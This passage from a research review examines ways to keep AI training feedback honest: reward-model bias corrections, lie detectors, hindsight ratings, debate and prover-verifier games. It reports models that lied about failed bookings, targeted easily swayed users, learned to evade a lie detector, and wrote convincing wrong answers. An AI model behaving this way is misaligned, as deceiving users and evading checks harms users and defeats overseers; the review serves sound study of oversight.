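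Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful information inside the reward model, so subtracting a single direction cannot remove only the harmful part. Papadatos and Freedman had some success with a similar probe, but they trained it to treat agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong, whereas Fein and colleagues' direction covered agreement whether the user was right or wrong.

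### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

Another approach is to reward a policy for responding to evidence and penalise it for responding to social pressure. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) did this without using human approval as a training signal. They wrote 800 sets of materials, each with a question, an opinion and two passages of evidence, one for the opinion and one against it. In one set, the user claims that a universal basic income would reduce poverty. The user speaks as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate, and the passage may support or contradict the claim.

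For each passage, the researchers first recorded the model's answer without any pressure. A second model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, then compared the answers given under pressure with this baseline. The reward had five terms:

- **Pressure resistance** is higher when the answer does not contradict the baseline.
- **Context fidelity** is higher when the baseline implies the answer.
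- **Position consistency** applies when the evidence opposes the user, and rewards taking the side that the evidence supports.
- **Agreement suppression** subtracts reward for hedging or for endorsing the user's opinion.
- **Factual correctness** gives extra weight to matching the baseline in mathematics and physics.

The training reduced sycophancy by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models on Sharma and colleagues' test of whether a user's wrong suggestion sways a model. Llama 3.1 still gave in 55.0% of the time, down from 71.5%. The improvement is more convincing because the test used a form of pressure absent from the training data. On ELEPHANT, emotional validation and indirect language fell by 11 to 18 points, but the models accepted users' framing and took their side in moral disputes as much as before.

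Removing any one reward term mainly worsened the behaviour that term was meant to control. Without the pressure-resistance term, for example, answers shifted about five times as much between low and high pressure. This supports the claim that the terms control different behaviours, but some match was likely because the measures closely resemble the rewards and use the same text-comparison model.

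The agreement term in the reward also penalizes endorsing the user's opinion when the evidence supports it, so the other terms have to outweigh that loss. The reward's penalty on hedging could discourage honest uncertainty when the evidence is mixed. The method uses the model's own earlier answer as the baseline and trains the model to give the same answer under pressure, so any mistake in the earlier answer becomes part of the target.

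### New biases in place of old ones

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

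An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives one point for length and one for confidence, and a policy produces either short confident answers or long cautious ones, equally often. Both kinds score 1, so the two rewards cancel out and training favours neither. If a developer removes the point for length, cautious answers score 0 while confident ones still score 1. With β = 3, training then raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 95%.

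Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction of the reward model from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or removes real quality. A developer who checked the corrected model on such a set would see that length no longer mattered, but could not tell from this whether the correction had worked. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the trained policy will produce a different mix of answers. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out these failures.

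A developer also cannot correct a bias that nobody has noticed. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembles the writing of particular AI models. The correlations between resemblance and score averaged about 0.1, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. A reward model could pass every test for length, formatting and flattery and still have this bias.

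Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by using it to train a policy or to select answers with best-of-N. They suggest doing this with at least two different starting policies. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. A fall in correctness can reveal harm from a bias that nobody has named, but measuring correctness requires ground truth or careful judgement.

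## Can a few careful judgements correct many quick ones?

A few hundred careful judgements can correct the average of thousands of quick ones, as long as developers choose the answers to check at random. Correcting training this way is harder, because training needs a score for each answer, not just an average, and a correction goes out of date once the model being trained starts to produce different answers. Researchers have also tried sending suspicious answers for careful review, giving some evaluators more weight, and using quick judgements to repair training examples.

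### Correcting an average

Suppose evaluators quickly judge 10,000 answers and approve 70% of them. The developers then pick another 200 answers at random and collect both a quick and a careful judgement of each. If careful approval is 12 percentage points lower on those 200, the corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%. In general,

corrected average = average quick judgement + average of (careful − quick)

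where the first average comes from the large set and the second from the small one. The quick judgements can be badly biased without biasing the result, because the second term measures their average error.

The uncertainty depends on how often the two kinds of judgement disagree. Suppose quick evaluators approved 30 answers that careful ones rejected, and rejected 6 that careful ones approved. The difference is 24 out of 200, or 12 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the true figure probably lies between 52% and 64%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 double-checked answers, so even a million quick judgements would barely narrow the range.

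The 200 careful judgements alone would give an estimate of 58%, plus or minus 6.8 points. Adding the corrected quick judgements narrows the margin to 5.7 points, which would otherwise take about 290 careful judgements.

They can also make the estimate worse. If the disagreements were 54 and 30 instead of 30 and 6, the gap would still be 12 points, but its standard error would be 4.5 points. The careful judgements alone would have a standard error of only 3.5. Newer methods, known as prediction-powered inference, avoid this by multiplying every quick judgement by a number λ:

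estimate = λ × average quick judgement + average of (careful − λ × quick)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the quick judgements, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. The best value is about 0.7 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. With the best λ and plenty of quick judgements, a developer needs fewer careful judgements, by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the two kinds, which is about 40% in the first case and 1% in the second.

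### How much labelling this saves

Actual savings have been modest. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used automatic metrics as the quick measure and crowdworkers' judgements as the accurate one. The metrics mostly counted the words that an answer shared with a reference answer. On summaries and answers to questions, the correction reduced the number of human judgements needed by only 7% to 13%.

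Chaganty and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can guarantee a lower variance from the same information. The number of judgements needed without the metric, divided by the number needed with it, is

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human judgement. The other term, γ, compares the disagreement among people judging the same answer with the real variation between answers. With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the ratio is 1.14, a saving of about 12%. Even a perfect metric would save only half of the judgements at that level of disagreement.

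Developers can therefore also save money by making the accurate judgements more consistent. When crowdworkers edited a summary to improve it instead of rating it, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But editing cost about 40 cents per summary, compared with 15 cents for a rating, and the amount of editing a summary needs is not quite the same as its overall quality.

Better automatic metrics have only modestly reduced the need for human judgements. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared translation systems using dozens of these metrics. On two of their datasets, the best metrics saved 13.5% and 15.5% of human judgements, while BLEU, an older word-matching metric, saved about 1%.

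The main reason to use the correction is to remove bias. When Gao and colleagues relied on an AI judge alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time, compared with close to 95% after the correction. The careful sample should not be tiny. In simulations with only 20 careful judgements, a standard test found differences that did not exist up to 12% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the sample size in advance.

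Quick human judgements may be more useful than automatic metrics. In Wen and colleagues' pilot study, evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated with correctness at 0.49, which implies a saving of about 24%.

### Why the correction expires

The 12-point gap in the example applies only to answers like those the developers sampled. Training changes the model's answers, favouring those that quick evaluators overrate. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, RLHF raised approval by 14.3 points with hardly any gain in correctness. A developer who had measured the gap before training and subtracted it from the approval scores before and after would still have reported an improvement of about 14 points.

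Correcting for evaluators' error rates is more robust, but it has a similar weakness. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes this approach with AI judges. In the example, careful evaluators approved 116 of the 200 answers, and quick evaluators approved 110 of those (95%). Quick evaluators also approved 30 of the 84 bad answers, a false positive rate of 36%. If s is the true share of good answers, quick approval should be

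0.95 × s + 0.36 × (1 − s)

Setting this equal to 70% gives s = 58%, the same as before. This version allows s to change but assumes the error rates stay the same, so it still works if training produces more good answers but fails if the bad answers become more convincing. Suppose training leaves s at 58% but raises the false positive rate by 18 percentage points, as it did for programs in Wen and colleagues' study. The quick approval rate rises to 78%, and a developer using the old error rates would conclude that 71% of the answers were good.

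Chaganty and colleagues report that participants in summarisation contests tuned their systems until the summaries scored as well as human-written ones on the automatic metric ROUGE, but that people saw hardly any improvement. They also found that metrics trained to predict human judgements often worked poorly on systems that were not in their training data.

Developers therefore need a new sample of careful judgements after each substantial round of training. If they use earlier results to decide what to check next, they also need a method that accounts for this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on evaluating AI this way assumes a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier judgements, and develops a method for plans that do.

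Even an up-to-date average cannot improve training by itself. Subtracting 12 points from every answer's score leaves the answers in the same order, so the policy would learn the same thing. To change what it learns, developers need to know which answers the quick evaluators misjudged.

### Sending suspicious answers for review

The lie detector Cundy and Gleave tested is one way to find those answers. Careful reviewers label 5% of the 65,000 pairs to train the detector. Quick evaluators judge the rest, but a careful reviewer checks any answer the detector flags. The simulation assumed that careful reviewers recognise every lie they see.

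Developers can make the detector more or less sensitive. It caught about 91% of lies when it wrongly flagged about 1% of truthful answers, and about 68% when it wrongly flagged 0.1%. False alarms waste reviewers' time, so a developer who wants to save money has a reason to choose the less sensitive setting.

That choice could cause problems later, because sensitive detectors made honest models more likely. So did training on a fixed set of answers and a strong KL penalty, which helped even when the detector caught only about 70% of lies. With reinforcement learning and a detector that caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers, compared with 22% for the model the researchers started from. With a fixed set of answers and a detector that caught 82% of lies, the trained model lied in 15% of its answers. In some runs, the model instead learned to evade the detector. Cundy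 and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies.

The 5% figure covers only the cost of training the detector. The total number of careful judgements is

n / f + N × (d × f + a × (1 − f))

where N is the number of answers, f is the share that are lies, and n is the number of lies needed to train the detector. The detector flags a share d of the lies and a share a of the truthful answers. In the experiment, half of the answers were lies. With about 120,000 answers and a detector that catches 80% of lies, reviewers would have to make 54,600 careful judgements, which is hardly a few.

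With that many reviews, the developers could manage without the detector. Checking answers at random would expose 45.5% of the lies. In the experiment, an exposed lie scores −1, an undetected lie scores 2, and a truthful answer scores 1, so lies would average 0.64, less than truthful answers.

The detector is more useful when lies are rare. Suppose only 10% of answers are lies, and developers train a cheaper detector on 300 of them. It catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. The total falls to 18,000 careful judgements, or 15% of the answers. Spread at random, these would leave lies earning an average of 1.55, so lying would pay. With the detector, lies earn an average of −0.4, provided that the policy does not adapt to it. (The appendix prints different averages for random checking from those its formula gives, but they lead to the same conclusions.)

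Developers could avoid most of the reviews by automatically penalising whatever the detector flags. In preliminary tests, this also produced mostly honest policies when the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies. Lying increased again at more sensitive settings, where the detector also flagged many truthful answers.

The researchers trained and tested the detector on the same kind of example, so it might catch fewer lies of other kinds. A lie detector would presumably also miss answers that are wrong because the model doesn't know the facts. The researchers did not measure how helpful the truthful answers were, although the main reason to keep quick evaluators is to distinguish better honest answers from worse ones.

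### Giving some judgements more weight

Developers could also give more weight to the quick judgements that seem most informative. Response time could help identify these, because software can easily record it and people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this relationship to train reward models from fewer comparisons.

The usual explanation is that people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. In the version that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, the evidence after time t is

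(r(A) − r(B)) × t + random noise

A person chooses A when this total reaches ½ and B when it reaches −½. The chance of choosing A then works out as σ(r(A) − r(B)), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. But time adds information, because

r(A) − r(B) = (share choosing A − ½) / average time

The differences in time are fairly small. The average time is 0.25 units when the scores are equal, 0.23 when they differ by 1, and 0.15 when they differ by 3. A long answer or a distracted evaluator could easily hide such a difference.

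*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on simulated and real response times. Because some people are faster than others, the method compares each person's choices only with that person's other choices, and trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for faster choices. With simulated times, it needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary reward model. The real times were not a useful signal. They came from MultiPref, a collection of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, who also filled in ratings and reasons for each choice, which may have obscured how long the choice itself took.

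Agreement between evaluators worked better. MultiPref has four judgements of each pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues trained the reward model to predict larger gaps for pairs on which all four agreed. The model's score on a general test rose by 3.0 points, and it matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes several judgements per pair, so using fewer pairs may not save labour. Asking people whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

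Other proposals estimate how reliable each evaluator is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives more influence to comparisons on which reliable evaluators agree. It starts from a weight of 1 − H, where H is the entropy of their votes, a measure of how divided they are. The weight is 1 when the votes are unanimous, about 0.5 when evaluators with 90% of the total reliability choose the same answer, and 0 when the votes are evenly split.

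*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests checking whether people make the same choice on another day, with different wording or with the answers in a different order. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a person's judgements shift with their state during the work, so a single score per person may be too simple.

All these signals can reduce random error, but they do not separate quality from persuasion. Response time indicates how strongly a person prefers an answer, whatever the reason. Bulian and colleagues' raters were faster when they gave high marks, so giving extra weight to fast judgements could reward answers whose faults the raters did not take the time to find. A consistency check would not catch an evaluator who always prefers flattery. If three of four evaluators fall for the same polished mistake, a method based on agreement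 will treat the fourth as unreliable.

Developers could measure evaluators' accuracy better by checking how often they agree with a sample of careful judgements. If evaluators make mistakes independently, the best weight for each one is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that they are right. Someone who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, slightly more than the combined weight of three people who are right 60% of the time (0.41 each). But a persuasive answer tends to mislead many evaluators at once, so their mistakes are not independent, and these weights will not fully correct for them.

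### Replacing faulty examples

Quick judgements may do less harm if developers use them to improve the training examples instead of training the policy on them directly. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, compared these two uses. Both began with a model that had learned to imitate a set of sample answers, some of them faulty. In one, the researchers applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other, iterative label refinement, has four steps:

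1. Split the sample answers into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Use each model to write new answers to the prompts in the other half, where it has not memorised the mistakes.
3. Ask evaluators to compare each new answer with the original. Replace the original if they prefer the new one, up to a limit of 10% or 15% of the set, starting with their most confident choices.
4. Train a fresh model on the revised set and repeat.

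In most experiments, a small language model stood in for the unreliable evaluators and also wrote the sample answers for a larger model. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. DPO helped little or not at all and sometimes made the model worse, while label refinement improved it in all four settings. Replacing answers without comparisons also made the model worse, so even unreliable judgements were of some use.

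DPO did work when the comparisons were always correct. Ye and colleagues think that when comparisons are unreliable, a weak KL penalty lets the policy learn the evaluators' mistakes, while a strong one keeps it too close to the starting model to unlearn the mistakes in the sample answers. Label refinement avoids both problems because each round trains a new model from scratch.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with people. Online workers wrote sample answers to 1,000 instructions, spending one to two minutes on each. Others compared pairs of answers, spending 30 to 60 seconds on each pair, without looking anything up. Each method had two rounds of 1,000 comparisons. Label refinement improved the model quickly and steadily. DPO with a strong KL penalty improved it slowly, while DPO with a weak penalty improved it quickly at first and then levelled off. DPO was therefore less effective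 than label refinement with hurried people, but it failed outright only with simulated evaluators.

One worker, asked to explain the term "random forest", described an unmapped forest. An evaluator replaced this with the model's answer, which correctly described a machine learning method. Such mistakes are easy to spot, and Ye and colleagues note that the human results most resembled their simulations with reliable comparisons. GPT-4o judged the final models in the human study, so some of the improvement may have been in persuasiveness. The mathematics and database tasks are better evidence of a gain in quality because they had known right answers.

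Label refinement still depends on evaluators being right more often than wrong. Suppose 60% of the original answers and 60% of the new ones are correct, independently of each other. In 24% of pairs only the original is correct, and in another 24% only the new answer is. If evaluators choose the correct answer in these pairs 60% of the time and developers accept all their choices, the accuracy of the training set rises by 4.8 points. If they choose it only 45% of the time, accuracy falls by 2.4 points. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, evaluators were wrong more often than right when they judged answers from a model trained with RLHF, so label refinement could also spread mistakes when answers are that convincing.

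### Filtering feedback from users

Feedback from a product's users is harder to check because a model may learn to treat some users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a kind of signal that OpenAI has also used. The models gave therapy-style support, booked travel, advised on risky choices and discussed politics.

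When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the models learned it within a few rounds. The booking assistant, for example, claimed that a failed booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about one. In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only some of the users give positive ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

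A correction to the average would probably miss this. A random sample of 200 conversations would include about four with susceptible users. If those users wrongly approved all four, the gap between quick and careful approval would grow by two percentage points, less than the standard error in the earlier example. The risk is smaller with paid annotators because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general.

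The researchers tried to solve the problem by having another AI model filter out conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. They tested four versions. One used a general instruction, another a longer set of principles, a third a five-point scale of harm, and the fourth used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

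In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce such replies from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by questioning their choice of destination. The filter often failed to recognise this as harmful.

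Adding ordinary safety examples did not help much either, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. But they improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. When only 2% of users were susceptible, those tests showed no difference between the trained model and the original, even without the safety examples.

The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, so the results do not show how often this happens in real products. The descriptions also usually made the susceptible users obvious, although the effect persisted when the researchers removed the most direct clues. Developers could check for this effect by taking a separate careful sample from each group of users. But they would first have to work out which groups to compare, without labels showing which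 real users are easily influenced.

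## Does judging later, or with help, remove the reward for misleading?

When evaluators judge an answer after seeing its consequences, the model gets no reward for false claims that those consequences expose. It can still be rewarded for misleading them when the consequences don't show what they missed. Giving evaluators help while they judge, such as a critique or a debate between AI models, has reduced the reward for misleading in some experiments but has not removed it. A helper that argues for the wrong verdict can make evaluators judge worse than they would without help.

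### Ratings after the outcome

Someone who rates advice straight away has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing evaluators the outcome before they rate the advice. Waiting for real outcomes could expose people to harm, so a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, which the paper calls hindsight simulation.

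Suppose a customer needs a TV with 8K resolution and a sales chatbot claims that a certain model has it. The purchase is worth 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. A customer who is 95% sure of the claim expects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 and rates the chatbot on that basis. A simulator that is given the product details but not the conversation might estimate the chance at 10%, which gives −0.8. A more confident sales pitch could raise the customer's estimate but not the simulator's. The conversation still affects the later rating through what the customer buys, which is how good advice is rewarded.

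### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. Each customer chose among three items, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features but the customer could not, and some listings left a feature unspecified. The customer needed one particular feature and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. The customer's true utility was:

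- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying an item that lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid

In one example, two of the three TVs had 8K resolution, one for $1,438 and the other for $1,860. Buying the $1,438 TV would have scored 1, and buying the $1,860 TV would have scored 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the third TV, at $1,010, also had 8K, although its listing gave no resolution, and the customer bought it.

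A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the customers, the evaluators and the outcomes. It compared conversations with two stores' chatbots and chose the better service, either right after the conversations or after learning whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. Each version of the training used 10,000 of these comparisons. The table shows the results for a small Llama 2 chatbot after reinforcement learning, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

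| When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by a weaker model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. Both rose when the ratings were made with hindsight. The researchers found the same pattern with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

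They then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people, who asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of five. Buyers learned whether the item met their requirement, and then everyone rated the service again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
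| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test that relied on quick ratings would not have shown which chatbot was misleading people.

Training on shopping alone also affected honesty on other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions designed to elicit false answers, models trained with hindsight were more accurate than those trained on immediate ratings. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented information, accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training with hindsight. Most of the gap between the two methods on that test therefore came from immediate ratings lowering accuracy, since hindsight raised it by only one percentage point.

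### Where hindsight falls short

The training used no human ratings. To check their simulated evaluator, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people, and the majority preferred the same store as the evaluator every time. But ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%.

The weaker simulator in the table made more mistakes, yet utility stayed positive. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort a simulation that does not depend on what the chatbot says. Using such a simulation protects against persuasion but not against consistent factual errors. In the TV example, a simulator that wrongly put the chance of 8K at 70% would value the purchase at 0.4, and training would reward the chatbot for steering customers towards that TV. The method therefore works best when developers have reliable information about outcomes,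 as they did in the shop, where they had a complete list of features.

A simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated gap in utility between two policies by at most

D × γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

where D is the largest possible difference in reward at a single step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. With D = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 after fifty steps. Career advice may matter for decades, so a short simulation could miss most of its effects, while a long one gives the simulator more opportunities to go wrong.

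Even an accurate outcome may not expose a false claim. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said only the $950 machine did, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so the customer would not have learned about the cheaper machine from the outcome. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the evaluator full information, but in practice that is close to having ground truth.

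Flattery could survive for the same reason. If a chatbot encourages someone not to apologise to a friend, that person will see what happens next, but not what would have happened after an apology. If the friendship ends, they may decide that the chatbot was right about the friend. An evaluator who saw simulations of both choices would have more evidence, but the simulator would have to predict how two people behave, which is probably harder than predicting whether a TV has a feature.

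Developers could also collect real ratings later, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends. This avoids the simulator's errors but takes longer, and other events also affect the outcome. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers who train for long-term welfare must say whose welfare counts and over what period. Students might rate a strict tutor low during the course and high after the exam, so the choice of date partly determines what counts as quality.

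### Critiques and evidence

Many answers have no later outcome to check them against, so researchers have tried to help evaluators find faults while they judge. One early method was to have a model write a critique. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which people who saw critiques alongside summaries found about 50% more flaws. That result doesn't show what happens when the critique is wrong.

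Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which its confidence was low and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time. Different groups of crowdworkers saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

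When raters saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64.0%, close to the 61.5% without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Evidence alone was the only form of help that improved some judgements without making others worse. These results are split by whether the AI's verdict was right, not by whether the sentence was true, so they do not give the false positive rate.

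The benefit had disappeared by a later round, when crowdworkers from the same pool were more practised and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them with the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Developers would have to keep testing whether a form of help still works for the people using it.

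In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, when the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct choice were about eleven times higher with evidence for and against each option than with a conventional explanation. But recognising a helper's mistake does not always change a person's judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts used an AI judge to rate teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors planted in its output. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

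### One adviser or two

Debate gives the evaluator two helpers that argue for opposite answers. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can expose them. Early results were mixed. Written arguments for both sides did not help people answer hard reading questions, as the second section described. Other experiments found a benefit, mainly when the debaters could quote a text that the evaluator could not see.

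In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They gave a first verdict, spent three rounds with either one AI adviser or two opposing ones, and then gave a final verdict. The lone adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. Combining the results by the adviser's position gives these accuracy rates:

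| Help | First verdict | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two advisers in a debate | 63% | 70% |

A lone adviser arguing for the wrong answer persuaded people to accept it 63% of the time. When people started with the right answer and such an adviser disagreed with them, they abandoned it in about half the sessions. In debates, the wrong side won only 30% of the time.

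In training, the incentive to be right depends on how much more often an adviser succeeds when it is right than when it is wrong. A lone adviser won acceptance 84% of the time when right and 63% when wrong, a gap of 21 percentage points. In a debate, the right side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a gap of 40 points. Debate nearly doubled the incentive to be right, though debaters still misled people fairly often.

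A developer who only wants accurate verdicts might prefer a single adviser to a debate. If people trusted every adviser as much as they did in this experiment, a single adviser would lead to more accurate verdicts whenever it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is more useful when the AI is often wrong or when training rewards it for misleading.

### Do critics reduce false positives?

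The clearest measurements come from AI judges. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a strong model solved difficult programming or logic problems and defended its answers. A weaker model then judged each answer, with or without a critic that agreed or disagreed with it. The researchers tried five pairings of strong and weak models, including 2026 versions of Gemini and Claude.

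In three of the five pairings, the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. The other two pairings showed no overall improvement. Their critics were no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and they made the judge less careful. In one of these pairings, the judge did its own checking for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for only 16% to 31% with one.

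Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, so a single independent critique may work as well as a full debate and use fewer resources. But Elasky and colleagues tested only the judge's verdicts and did not train a policy on them. A lower false positive rate may also leave some incentive to mislead. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of convincing wrong answers without a critic and 30% with one. On a question the policy cannot answer, bluffing earns an average reward of 0.3 instead of 0.4. If "I don't know" earns nothing, bluffing is still the better strategy.

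### Persuasive debaters

A debater can also exploit weaknesses in how people judge arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: returning to its opening claims to anchor the reader's judgement, arguing with logical fallacies, using jargon or writing at greater length. Both sides had the same evidence, and the researchers gave the trick to the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others.

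The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2. Moving a trick from one side to the other would therefore change the result by about 17 points. The four tricks had similar effects, but the study was too small to confirm any of them individually. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a trick, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

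The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers kept only debates in which a trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged when they added a trick, so the opponent never had a chance to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. Exposing such faults is the main purpose of debate. On the other hand, the debaters were told which tricks to use, and a policy trained to win might find more effective ones.

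Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the correct answer may have been easier to see in two of them. Participants who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that evidence helps more reliably than argument, although people who had already worked out the answer may have been more likely to cite evidence.

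### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can train the policy to write answers that evaluators can check, instead of adding a helper. OpenAI researchers tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They first trained a model only to reach correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

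The researchers then trained two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. Each round has two steps:

1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from earlier versions of the prover.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

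The next round of training teaches the verifier to reject the tricks that worked in the sneaky solutions. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write, so a wrong solution would earn no reward for being persuasive.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the starting model's solutions and much more often correct. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy the "legibility tax".

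People also found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot as training went on, although the researchers warn that this part of the study was a pilot with design flaws. The training therefore also produced a model good at writing convincing wrong answers. Both steps require known right answers during training, even if people later use the prover without them.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the finished solution in a form that is easier to check. The solutions became more readable without becoming less accurate, but nobody has measured whether this helps people judge them.

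### A separate reward for confessing

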